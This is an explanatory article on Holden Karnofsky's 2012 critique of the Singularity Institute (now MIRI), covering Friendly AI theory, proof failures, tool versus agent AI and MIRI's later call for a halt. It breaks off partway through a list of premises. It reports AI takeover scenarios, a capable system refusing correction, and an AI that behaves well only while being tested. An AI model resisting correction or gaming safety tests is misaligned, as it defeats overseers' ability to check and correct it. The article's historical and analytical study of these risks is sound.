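# GiveWell's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute and the later reversal on AI risk

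## GiveWell, the Singularity Institute and the 2012 post

GiveWell investigates charities and publishes recommendations for donors. The Singularity Institute was a small Californian non-profit that worked on the dangers of computers far more intelligent than people. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an essay explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. In May 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell and that Karnofsky led, made the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a major priority.

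### The evaluator and the Institute

GiveWell began with eight friends in the finance industry who wanted to know where to donate and found that charities published little about whether their work succeeded. In 2007 two of them, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs to work on the project full time and raised $300,000 from former co-workers, according to GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018). Both were 26 and had been hedge-fund analysts, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Former Hedge-Fund Analysts Turn Attention to Charities* (2007).

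In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), Karnofsky summed up GiveWell's early framework as "proven, cost-effective, scalable". A charity needed to have evidence that its programme worked, do a lot of good per dollar, and be able to put more money to the same use. Scale mattered because GiveWell's staff chose their recommendations without knowing how much money would follow, so they needed charities that could absorb a small sum or a very large one. An aid group that repeats a tested programme can do that, but a research group whose main product is a theory about machines that don't yet exist fits the framework badly, however good the theory is.

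By MIRI's own account, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that such a machine would not automatically share human values, and the Institute turned most of its research to that problem. Its tax filings for 2010 to 2012, which Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reproduces, list its aims as developing the theory of safe self-improving AI, building a research community around it, and otherwise improving "the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances".

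Much of the Institute's visible activity was online writing and events. Yudkowsky had written the Sequences, more than a million words of online essays, largely about how to reason well, and in 2009 he started the community blog LessWrong. The Institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology. The essays, blog and conference attracted people who wanted to do as much good as possible with their money, some of whom also followed GiveWell.

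The Singularity Institute was small. Karnofsky gave its 2009 budget as $541,080. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed staff that February, they put spending at around $500,000 a year and the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the technology investor Peter Thiel. Four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000. All of these figures except the 2009 budget are rough and come from a conversation.

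### The Institute's argument in six steps

Before 2012 the Institute's case was hard to find in short form. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director in November 2011, conceded as much in a comment under Karnofsky's post: until recently, a reader who wanted the basics had to go to the Sequences or to an academic book chapter by Yudkowsky. Karnofsky linked to the most concise summary he knew and then gave his own impression of what the Institute believed. In paraphrase:

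1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years someone will build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. This AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and will try to make the score as high as possible.
3. Its superior intelligence will give it enough power to reshape the world in pursuit of that score, and humans will not be able to stop it.
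4. It is therefore crucial that the utility function be reasonably in harmony with what humans want. The Institute called an AGI with such a function "Friendly". A Friendly AGI would improve the world by human standards, while an "Unfriendly" one would in effect wipe out humanity, or do worse.
5. Unless the builders take great care, the utility function will be Unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible.
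6. It is therefore crucial to work out a theory of Friendliness for the first powerful AGI. Whoever develops the theory could build the machine themselves or pass the theory on to others who are building one.

The argument assumes that AGI may come this century, that it will try to maximize a score, that nobody will be able to resist it, and that few scores are harmless. The need for a theory follows from the last two assumptions together. A rule for scoring outcomes gives no weight to anything its designers forgot to include, and a system powerful enough to remake the world would sacrifice those things to raise its score. If people could switch the machine off and try again, they could discover such omissions by experience. The Institute assumed they could not, so it wanted the theory finished before the machine was built.

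An AGI can be Unfriendly in the Institute's sense without hating anyone. It only has to get its highest score in a world with no room for people. The argument's first step requires only "some chance" of AGI and does not predict that it will arrive by any date. How large that chance must be before it should determine where anyone donates is a separate question, and Karnofsky and the Institute's supporters disagreed about it.

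In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) argued that a donor should worry about AI ahead of other catastrophes, a point the six steps don't establish. He ranked AI first among existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. He argued that a Friendly superintelligence could prevent the other catastrophes, whereas averting a disaster from synthetic biology would gain only some years or decades before the next dangerous technology arrived. He also thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to be total, because some people would probably survive a nuclear war or an engineered plague in stocked bunkers, while a superintelligence that saw humans as a threat could go looking for them.

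The claim about carrying over assumes that people deal with the risk by building a Friendly AGI. If they instead build no AGI at all, they remove one danger but have no AGI to protect them from the rest.

### From first contact to the post

Karnofsky met people from the Institute's circle in 2007, the year he and Hassenfeld started GiveWell, including Michael Vassar, who became the Institute's president in 2009, and Carl Shulman, who later worked there. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalled that he found the subject fascinating and accepted that a powerful AI would not necessarily share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge whether the Institute's ideas were important, and took the lack of support from recognized experts as the best evidence he had.

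On 29 June 2010, he wrote in *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post on GiveWell's blog, that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, that managing them deserved serious discussion, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the discussion off. He did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for a donor, but he intended to learn more, starting with that year's Summit, and was open to changing his mind in either direction. He admitted that his knowledge at that point came only from two blogs and from talking to Vassar.

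In the comments under the blog post, one reader objected that Friendly AI did not suit GiveWell's standard methodology. Karnofsky agreed and said he hoped to broaden the methodology over time. In August he wrote that a project expected to cut the odds of a major planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would be worth a lot of investment, but that he had discussed many proposals and was not convinced any of them had a significant expected effect. It also bothered him that the usual arguments for existential-risk charities seemed likely to sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the staff. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether he still held his position on the Institute, he replied that he endorsed all three points of the original post. So four months before the critical essay, Karnofsky had already said publicly that AI risk deserved serious attention and that the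 Institute was a poor place to donate.

During 2011 Karnofsky put more effort into the question, mostly in his own time. He was later unsure why, but thought it was probably because GiveWell was considering how to assess ideas that could not meet its usual tests, and because more people were asking him about donating to the Institute. The interview with the Institute's staff took place in February, and he posted his notes to GiveWell's mailing list on 30 April. On 10 May he called Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave money to the Institute. Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn continued the discussion by email until late June, and much of it was about whether an AGI would have to act in the world or could simply report its conclusions (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

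On 8 September 2011, *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) introduced a new arm of GiveWell's research process that would consider any giving opportunity in any sector. It would take about 25% of the staff's research time, and donors had committed at least $1 million to whatever it chose. That sum was roughly twice the Institute's annual spending, so a favourable verdict could have changed the Institute's finances. Until then, GiveWell's staff could tell anyone who asked that the Institute fell outside their field. Because GiveWell Labs was open to every sector, they now needed other reasons to turn the Institute down.

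By this time Karnofsky no longer thought his doubts were a layman's misunderstandings. None of the supporters he spoke to had explained to his satisfaction why an AGI would act rather than advise, and friends in technical fields tended to find the advising kind intuitive. He published his reasons on 11 May 2012, on LessWrong rather than the GiveWell blog, because he believed everyone interested would see them there.

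### What the post contained, and whose view it was

Karnofsky devoted most of the post's argument to three objections. He thought that an AGI built to maximize a supposedly Friendly utility function would still be extraordinarily dangerous. In his view, the Institute had also neglected the difference between a "tool", which works out the best action and reports it, and an "agent", which carries it out. Finally, he thought the Institute's scenario was highly unlikely because it required so many particular things to be true at once. He had further doubts about how soon AGI would arrive, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack humans at all, but he gave them little weight and said he would have found the Institute's case strong if they had been the only objections. He then assessed the organization and found no specific evidence that its people were suited to the task they had set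 themselves. He also rejected the argument, popular with supporters, that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation when the stakes are so high, and advised donors to withhold their money.

This last piece of advice went further than declining to recommend the Institute, because Karnofsky thought that withholding funds would probably serve its mission better than donating, partly by giving it an incentive to improve. The case for the Institute having some funding still seemed stronger to him than the case for it having as much as it then did. Donors committed to reducing existential risk could use a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money until the donor names recipients, and announce that the money would later go to organizations in that field.

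Muehlhauser agreed that the mission mattered more than the organization. He wrote in his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that if a group appeared that was more effective at reducing AI risk and just as flexible, the Institute should probably fold and try to move its donors and best people to that group. But he expected reforming the Institute to be easier than starting again, since it had already gathered attention, donors and staff in a field with very few potential recruits, though he acknowledged that a new group would begin without the Institute's bad reputation. Which of the two men was right depends largely on how quickly a good replacement could have formed, and there was little evidence about that in 2012.

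GiveWell as an organization endorsed only the post's decision not to recommend the Institute. Karnofsky had spent more time on the Institute than any of his colleagues. They agreed with his overall conclusion, but he warned that they had not necessarily engaged with each of his arguments and asked readers to attribute those to him alone. Nine people, including Hassenfeld and Amodei, had commented on a draft, which he said did not mean they agreed with it. He also wrote that the Institute's own arguments were too vague for his objections to amount to a tight case that its work had little or negative value.

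The refusal also did not depend entirely on the arguments about AI. Karnofsky wrote that he would have been extremely wary of funding an organization with such apparent weaknesses even if he had fully accepted its mission and seen no other group pursuing a comparable one. A reader could therefore disagree with him about tools and agents, or about the odds of the whole scenario, and still agree with the decision to refuse the grant.

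Karnofsky said he could not promise to read every comment, but he would read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words that the Institute's executive director or a majority of its board had endorsed as an official response. Muehlhauser had already reviewed the draft and commented that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about past organizational competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Yudkowsky replied on tool AI on 12 June, and Muehlhauser posted a longer, point-by-point reply on 10 July. The authorized material, which also included Muehlhauser's earlier comment on recent improvements at the Institute, totaled fewer than 14,000 words. By September Karnofsky had responded to both replies in the comments.

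In the post, Karnofsky called the reduction of global catastrophic risks, particularly those that could lead to human extinction, a "relatively high-potential cause" and noted that it was on the working agenda of GiveWell Labs. He was speaking of such risks in general, not AI in particular. Even so, he had less to reverse later, because in 2012 he rejected one organization and its theory of the danger while already planning to investigate the wider field.

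The Open Philanthropy Project, which changed course on AI risk in 2016, grew out of GiveWell Labs. GiveWell announced the transition in August 2014. The project separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and now operates as Coefficient Giving. GiveWell's recommendations of proven aid charities were separate throughout, and the 2016 decision did not alter them. The 2012 and 2016 verdicts are still directly connected, because Karnofsky had considered the Institute as a candidate for GiveWell Labs in 2012.

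## Would work on "Friendly" AI reduce the danger?

The Institute wanted a theory of Friendliness finished before anyone built an AGI, because it expected no second attempt. Karnofsky doubted that such a theory would help. He thought it more than 90% likely that building a machine on the best available theory would still end in disaster, and more than 90% likely that the theory would have little to do with how AGI worked by the time it arrived.

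### Why a checked proof could still fail

Karnofsky set up his example to favour the Institute. In it, the Institute has built an AGI and has a formal argument, which it believes is airtight, that the machine's utility function is Friendly. 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the argument. The Institute then switches the machine on and lets it reshape the world. Karnofsky thought there was an over 90% chance that the outcome would be about as bad as with an Unfriendly AGI. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, and illustrated his thinking with a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography.

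Attackers have broken some systems that cryptographers had proved secure. Wei Dai pointed out that a proof can contain a mistake, or it can be correct but use a formal definition of "secure" that leaves out something important. Both problems still occurred after decades of work. He expected a proof of Friendliness to be harder to get right, probably by a large margin, and he thought researchers would not have decades to refine their methods.

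An encryption system from 1979 shows how a correct proof can mislead. As MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) recounts, Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his system only if they could factor a very large number, n. Nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer, so cryptographers called the system "provably secure". But the proof covers only an attacker who reads encrypted messages, not one who can also persuade the owner to decrypt something. The sender encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after dividing by n, and the owner decrypts it by finding a square root. An attacker can therefore pick a number x, send its square for decryption and get back a root y. Each square has four roots, so about half the time y is neither x nor −x, and the greatest common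 divisor of x − y and n is then one of the secret factors, which gives the attacker the key.

*Provable Security in the Real World* (Degabriele, Paterson and Watson, 2011), the review that Wei Dai recommended, warned that protocols can be vulnerable to attacks outside the scope of existing formal analyses. Koblitz and Menezes were harsher in *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), arguing that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to security and frequently produces confusing papers, though in some of the cases they examined the formal result agreed with common sense. Cryptography therefore gives good reason to think that an apparently airtight proof can fail, but it doesn't show how often a proof of Friendliness would fail, and the 90% figure was Karnofsky's own guess.

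Another commenter asked Wei Dai why he compared Friendliness with cryptography rather than with proofs that ordinary algorithms are correct, which seem to fail less often. He answered that programmers can run algorithms and weed out the bad ones before anyone tries to prove them correct, and that "correct" is easier to define than "secure". He thought Friendliness was even harder to test and define than security.

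Karnofsky thought Wei Dai's comment understated the danger. Programmers might translate their values into mathematics faithfully, but the values themselves could prove catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. Or the utility function might be safe while the AGI's model of the world was wrong, perhaps because of its starting assumptions. The AGI could then do terrible harm by misjudging the effects of its actions, and Karnofsky feared that the mistake might not show until it had already changed its surroundings substantially. By the Institute's own reasoning, even a small error in any of these places would probably lead to catastrophe.

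These objections rested on Karnofsky's general belief that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, in which people try something, observe the result and adjust. He described the Institute's plan as "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", with no experiment to test the theory first. The objections depend mostly on this premise, because engineers make errors in proofs, definitions and models all the time and recover by correcting them.

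Some readers questioned whether the Institute's plan excluded testing. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong thread from May 2012, one commenter asked who had ever proposed not to test. Elsewhere on the site, another found the 90% figure plausible if the builders had a single button to press and no way to test beforehand, but too high if they could test components, confine the system and wait until most experts agreed it was safe.

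Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was hard, but asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 capable reviewers would all miss something. He argued that the human mind is complicated but finite, so the number of things people want is limited, and so is the number of traps. If humanity had two hundred years and faced no penalty for a wrong guess, he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome". By adding the last condition, he granted much of Karnofsky's premise, because people who can guess wrong without penalty have a feedback loop. The two men disagreed about how far careful thought could replace that feedback.

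Yudkowsky also suspected that Karnofsky had misunderstood the purpose of the proofs. The Institute expected an AGI to rewrite its own code many times, and it wanted to prove that the AGI's goals would survive the rewriting. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survive 500 rewrites is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A valid proof that covers every rewrite removes this source of failure, but it can't show that the original goals were right. Yudkowsky said that safety depended mostly on proving the right thing, and he pointed to proposals that would also let the system detect errors in its own goals.

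By October 2013, the Institute's public position on proof was close to what Wei Dai had said. MIRI warned that the term "provable security" can mislead, and conceded in the title of its post that proofs don't guarantee Friendliness. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, another LessWrong post, argued that any real machine based on a provably Friendly design would contain compromises and errors, so it would need the same safety protections as a machine designed without proofs. It also warned that developers who ignored Friendliness would probably finish first.

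### Whether the theory would matter

A correct theory of Friendliness could still be useless if AI develops in a way the theory doesn't fit. Karnofsky called the Institute's scenario "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance", meaning that it requires several conditions to hold together. Each uncertain condition lowers the probability of the whole. For the theory to matter, AGI has to arrive as a distinct jump, before other kinds of AI make the theory obsolete. It also has to be possible for a machine to be extremely intelligent without being friendly.

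Karnofsky doubted that AI would jump straight to AGI. Specialized systems already outperformed people in a growing number of fields, and he thought they might improve our ability to prepare for AGI so much that older theories became useless, or might change the world beyond recognition. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that some of the Institute's work reminded him of someone designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet, or even before computers existed.

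Tallinn thought the burden of proof lay with the sceptics. He argued that human intelligence had disrupted the planet over the last 100,000 years, and he found it hard to imagine that machines as far above us as we are above insects would leave the world much as it was. He told Karnofsky that people should therefore be doing everything they could. This is a good argument that AGI would be important, but a much weaker one that a theory written decades in advance would describe the AGI people eventually build.

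Karnofsky also suggested that friendliness might be "baked in" to any successful AGI project. As far as he could tell, programmers had judged the intelligence of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and could judge Apple's assistant Siri only by how helpful it was. "Intelligent" often ends up meaning "does things that seem good to the programmer". If that remained true, developers would have to make a machine friendly for it to count as intelligent, and they wouldn't need a separate theory of friendliness.

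Karnofsky concluded that there was a more than 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be "essentially nonsensical, irrelevant and/or unimportant". His reason was that people know very little about how AI will develop. That ignorance is a reason to doubt any detailed scenario, but it also makes it hard to be over 90% confident about which ideas won't matter.

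### What the two estimates come to

Karnofsky didn't multiply his two figures, but a reader can. Let R mean that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals turns out to matter, and let S mean that an AGI built on the Institute's theory turns out well. Then:

P(R and S) = P(R) × P(S given R) < 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

So on his numbers there is less than a 1% chance that the theory both matters and works.

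The calculation requires the figure for success to be the chance of success in a world where the distinction matters. Karnofsky's example roughly fits, because it supposes that the Institute has already built the kind of AGI it describes. But he never said he meant the estimate this way, and relevance and success may be connected. If future AI runs on explicit goals that programmers can write down, the theory is more likely to be relevant and also easier to apply. Success would then be more likely given relevance than in general, so multiplying by the general figure would give too low an answer.

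"Over 90%" also gives only a lower bound. If both figures are 91%, the product is 0.81%. If both are 99%, it is 0.01%, and if both are 99.9%, it is one in a million. If Karnofsky was overconfident and the right figure in each case was 70%, the product would be 9%. Few people can tell by introspection whether they are 90% or 99% sure of something like this, yet the difference changes the answer a hundredfold. The two guesses show that Karnofsky was very doubtful, but they can't support a calculation of what a donation to the Institute was worth.

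A result just under 1% would not have settled the matter against the Institute either. In 2010 Karnofsky had called a 1% cut in the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe worth a lot of investment. For the product here to be that kind of reduction, the people who build AGI would also have to use the Institute's theory, and the donor's money would have to make a difference to that theory. But his case against donating relied more on the direction of the effect than on its size. He thought the Institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of human extinction. If it had any effect, he expected it to increase the risk by encouraging people to build agents when tools would be safer.

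### Muehlhauser's replies

Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, and in his July 2012 reply he added difficulties that Karnofsky hadn't mentioned. An AGI's values might change for the worse when it revised its understanding of what the world is made of. Even the most careful researchers alive might not be clever enough. Perhaps nobody would be altruistic enough to build a Friendly AGI when they could build one that gave them control of the universe. The idea might also be incoherent, since no one has ever seen a mind that stably optimizes the world according to a fixed set of preferences.

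Muehlhauser argued that none of this counted against trying. If, for illustration, an AGI built without any theory of Friendliness had a 1% chance of turning out well, and one built with the best theory had an 8% chance, the second would still fail more than 90% of the time, but the theory would have made a good outcome eight times as likely. Karnofsky needed a safer alternative to turn the difficulty of Friendliness into a reason not to work on it, and he offered tool AI. Muehlhauser therefore said that the objection about failed proofs "punts" to the objection about tools and fails if that one does.

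The logic is sound if the only choice is between building an AGI with the theory and building one without it. But having a theory can also affect whether anyone builds an AGI at all. A team that trusts a mistaken proof may launch a machine it would otherwise have held back. In the LessWrong thread on this objection, some commenters also worried about near misses. A machine that gets human values almost right might keep people alive in conditions worse than extinction, and a team that aims at human values could be more likely to build such a machine than one that ignores them. A defender of the Institute asked for reasons to believe this, and said he hoped a team that came to believe it would reconsider its plans. Commenters linked to earlier discussions, but nobody had a way to estimate the probability.

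Muehlhauser replied to Karnofsky's doubts about the theory's relevance by saying that Karnofsky had misunderstood what a Friendly AI research team would do. He said its members would become experts in what the mathematics of an AI system implies for the things people value, rather than pick one design and hope that the future matched it. Part of their job would be to judge which lines of research later developments were likely to make useless.

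He then gave an argument for working on AI risk that doesn't depend on a sudden jump. Machines will eventually perform most tasks because they are easy to copy and modify, but they won't necessarily do things we like. Some work could make it more likely that they do, and people should start it now because it may take a long time. Muehlhauser thought the change could be fast even if no AI ever improved itself. If hardware becomes powerful enough for AGI long before anyone writes the software, the first working program could go from one copy to ten billion as fast as people can copy software.

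This argument is also conjunctive, because all four steps have to be true. But each step is much easier to believe than the Institute's original premises, and the argument works whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually. Its conclusion is weaker, though. Someone who accepts every step has a reason to want research on AI risk, but may still doubt that a theory of Friendliness is the right research or that the Institute is the right organization to do it. One commenter pointed out that Muehlhauser had not discussed how large a team it would take to build the first AGI, and that if it took thousands of people, a non-profit was unlikely ever to have the resources. The companies that build today's most capable systems employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars a year, so the commenter had good reason to doubt that the Institute could build an AGI itself.

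Karnofsky accepted that his criticisms were weaker if the Institute had a broad mission, but he thought such a mission also raised the standard the Institute had to meet. If a group is trying to work out how to design a provably safe utility function without trial and error, a donor can find out who else is attempting it, agree on what the group should deliver, and check whether it does. A donor has much less to check if the group aims to reduce the risks from AGI in general and mostly builds a community for now. Karnofsky did not have the high confidence in the Institute's people that a donor would then need.

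Wei Dai asked him to describe an organization that would pass this test, and to say how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if the Institute's donors put their money into donor-advised funds instead. Muehlhauser said he would like to hear the answer too. The challenge was fair, because a standard that no group in a new field could meet would rule out the whole field, however important.

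### From building safe AI to calling for a halt

In October 2013, thirteen years after MIRI's founding, Karnofsky met its leaders to discuss strategy. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that Yudkowsky, MIRI's leading theorist, still had to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI, and that his next task was to do so as quickly as possible. Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked with MIRI, was extending a result about probability and mathematical logic from a November 2012 workshop.

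The later *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* has one section on specifying values and another on error-tolerant designs, which let operators correct mistakes after launch. Error tolerance partly answers Karnofsky's point about feedback loops, because people who can correct a running system get more than one attempt. But they still need a way to get a very capable system to accept correction, and they have to find it before the system is powerful enough to refuse.

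MIRI announced in 2020 that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it prioritized policy work and public communication over technical research, because its leaders thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its new aim was to persuade governments to stop the development of the most advanced AI. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and call for an international halt.

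Yudkowsky and Soares are at least as pessimistic as Karnofsky was in 2012, but about a different project. Karnofsky imagined a team that had deliberately chosen its AGI's goals and checked an apparently airtight proof of Friendliness. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about companies that train systems on enormous amounts of data without knowing what goals the training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to a proof of Friendliness, but they don't concede that one would have failed. MIRI's history therefore can't confirm Karnofsky's 90% figure. It does support his more modest claim that work on Friendliness theory would do little to reduce the danger, since MIRI's own leaders came to doubt that such work could succeed in time.

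The change of strategy also exposes a gap in Muehlhauser's reply. The difficulty of Friendliness counts against working on it whenever there is a better alternative, and building no AGI could be one, as well as tool AI. Muehlhauser considered and rejected this option in 2012. He wrote that nuclear weapons need rare materials and heavy equipment that inspectors can track, whereas AI research needs only a few computers. He added that nobody could recognize dangerous code before it existed, and that the incentives to build AGI were huge. MIRI now advocates the kind of ban that Muehlhauser, then its director, thought unenforceable. Part of his objection no longer applies, because developers now train the most capable systems on very large numbers of specialized chips, which governments could count and monitor, but the incentives to build AGI are no smaller.

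Other researchers have continued to work on proofs. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world, as part of the agenda of ARIA, a British government research funder. If researchers write the model down explicitly, other people can inspect and correct it, which partly addresses Karnofsky's worry that an AGI might have the right goals but the wrong picture of reality. But the proof holds only as far as the model is accurate. In August 2026, ARIA moved this work into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

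Researchers can now experiment on powerful AI systems before anyone builds an AGI, which they could not do in 2012. This gives them some of the feedback that Karnofsky found missing from the Institute's plan. His later essay *AI safety seems hard to measure* explains why the results of such experiments can mislead. He compared an AI in a safety test to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who hid his drug use with a sophisticated method and so seemed unusually clean during his sport's crackdown on drugs. An AI that can tell when people are testing it may behave well only during the test, so good results could make its builders more confident without making it any safer.

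### Does intelligence bring friendliness with it?

Karnofsky's forecast that the Friendly/Unfriendly distinction would prove irrelevant is still open, because nobody has yet built an AGI in the 2012 sense. So far it looks partly right. Today's leading AI systems are language models, which developers train to continue text and then adjust, often using people's ratings of their answers. No programmer writes a utility function for them, so a theory of how to write a Friendly one has had little application. But the broader question of whether a capable system will pursue the goals its designers intend, later known as the value alignment problem, is now the subject of a large field of research, and in this sense the distinction has become more important since 2012.

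The way companies train language models also resembles what Karnofsky had in mind when he wrote that friendliness might be baked in. People rate helpful answers highly, and the training makes such answers more common, so the same process makes the model more useful and better behaved. In 2023, Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued on LessWrong that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already make sensible judgements about what people value in ordinary situations. He thought this showed that specifying human values was easier than MIRI had suggested. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a highly intelligent AI to understand what humans want. They think the hard part is making the AI act on that understanding when it could do something else.

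Barnett's evidence does weaken one step in the Institute's 2012 argument. The Institute had expected designers to forget some of the things people value, but a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can often supply what they left out. The ability to describe what people value doesn't ensure that the model will pursue those things, however. The good behaviour of language models in everyday use is better evidence for Karnofsky's suggestion than this ability is, though it comes from situations in which people can still notice and correct mistakes.

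Tallinn had raised a related problem in his 2011 conversation with Karnofsky, when he quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying "when smart, smarter is more dangerous". Bostrom meant that making a fairly stupid machine smarter makes it safer, because it makes fewer mistakes, but past a certain level, more intelligence makes it better at getting things its owners don't want it to have. Watson and Siri were below that level, so their safety was little evidence of how machines above it would behave.

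*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) discusses a commercial version of the baked-in argument, in which companies will pay for as much safety as critical uses require because they can't sell unsafe AI systems for those uses. The essay finds some truth in this, especially as AI systems begin to act on their users' behalf. But it argues that existing markets and institutions adapt slowly while AI advances quickly, so we can't rely on them alone to make AI safe by default.

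The commercial argument also makes a weaker claim than Karnofsky's. If friendliness came with intelligence, companies would not have to pay for it separately. Suppose a company withholds its highly capable model from sale because the model keeps ignoring instructions. Commercial pressure would have worked as expected, but the model would be evidence against the idea that intelligence brings friendliness.

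## Tool AI and agent AI

Much of the dispute over Friendliness therefore depended on whether there was a safer way to build AGI. Karnofsky believed tool AI was one, and he was bothered that the Institute had published almost nothing about it.

### Two sets of instructions

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can change the settings to see another route and decides which, if any, to take. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as one could to any behaviour, but he said that no single quantity drives that behaviour, so the program has no reason to trick anyone.

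He generalized the example into two sets of instructions. The first step in both is to calculate which action, A, would maximize some quantity, P, given an existing data set, D.

- A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person: what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions also score well.
- An agent carries out A.

Tool AI and agent AI differ only in what happens after the calculation. A navigation display and a self-driving car could use the same route planner. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its top candidate answers with their scores.

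The definition allows a tool to be powerful, and Karnofsky was talking about an AGI that only reports. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he thought it was a category error to say that such a program wants anything, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people on purpose.

Karnofsky also insisted that tool AI was different from Oracle AI, which the Institute's circle had already discussed, because an Oracle has goals and a tool doesn't. Of the two versions of an Oracle he had come across, one was an Unfriendly AI that people lock in a box and question. The other had a utility function that gives it the goal of answering helpfully, and he thought this function would probably be as hard to design as a Friendly one. Yudkowsky never accepted the distinction between tools and Oracles. He called Karnofsky's proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle",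 because he doubted that a machine could plan that well without some of the machinery that makes goals dangerous.

### The conversation with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky had worked the idea out a year earlier, in a phone call and emails that he and Tallinn later published. On the phone he suggested that a computer able to calculate the results of different actions could report them instead of acting. Tallinn replied that the calculation itself had to be safe, because a very powerful machine might turn the entire planet into computing hardware to produce or check its answer.

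Two days later Karnofsky compared prediction with arithmetic. Once people knew how to make computers do sums, computers overtook them almost overnight, without needing to rewrite their own code or acquire anything. He thought the same could happen with prediction if someone worked out how to turn data into predictions. On 13 May he sketched a two-line program. The first line gives a prediction function some data and a hypothetical action, and the second prints the result.

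By 18 May he had expanded the sketch into a full planner, which works like this:

1. Read the user's request and construct a utility function, U, from it.
2. Take each possible action, a, and use the prediction function, f, and the fixed data, D, to predict its outcome, f(a, D).
3. Score the outcome with U and remember the action with the highest score so far.
4. When no actions remain, report the winner.

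In symbols, the program finds

a* = argmax U(f(a, D)), over all possible actions a

and then runs report(a*). An agent would run execute(a*) instead. Karnofsky imagined the report as something like the Google Maps display, which would break the plan into parts and show what each was likely to cause at different times and under different conditions. He thought that only the prediction function had to do anything beyond the abilities of existing people and computers, and he asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him.

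Tallinn chose the prediction function. To predict well in every field, it would have to be able to answer any question an Oracle could. In an earlier email he had asked what an Oracle would do with an extremely hard question, such as the unsolved computer science problem of whether P = NP, and what would stop it from doing damage while it looked for the answer. Karnofsky thought this was a sensible test for someone who feared their Oracle was unsafe, but he didn't think it applied to a program like his own.

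Tallinn was also worried about what other people might attach to the tool. A short "master" program could repeatedly query it for the best action and carry out each answer. His example was a loop that queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to add. He called the tool "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he was more afraid of a person using it to take over the world than of a badly chosen loop. He considered it safe with a well-meaning user who let other people check what they did with it. He wrote much less about this condition in the 2012 post than in the emails.

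Near the end of May, Tallinn presented Karnofsky with a dilemma. Either the tool was a narrow AI, safe only because it was much worse than people at something crucial, such as programming or predicting human behaviour, or it was really an Oracle that seemed safe because people pictured it doing a narrow job. Karnofsky didn't fully accept either description. He thought a machine could easily be intelligent enough to invent superweapons and cure every disease without being able to find improvements to its own general intelligence. Evolution had tested human general intelligence in the real world for millions of years, and the machine would have no such test. So far AI has developed in a different order, with language models becoming useful programmers long before any of them could cure diseases, although writing ordinary code is much easier than finding a better way to learn everything.

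### The argument of the 2012 post

When Karnofsky published the idea in May 2012, he made a case with four premises:

1. **Separability.** A program can work out which action scores best without carrying it out.
2. **Existing practice.** Practically all software already works as a tool or can easily do so, so people should expect AGI to work that way too.
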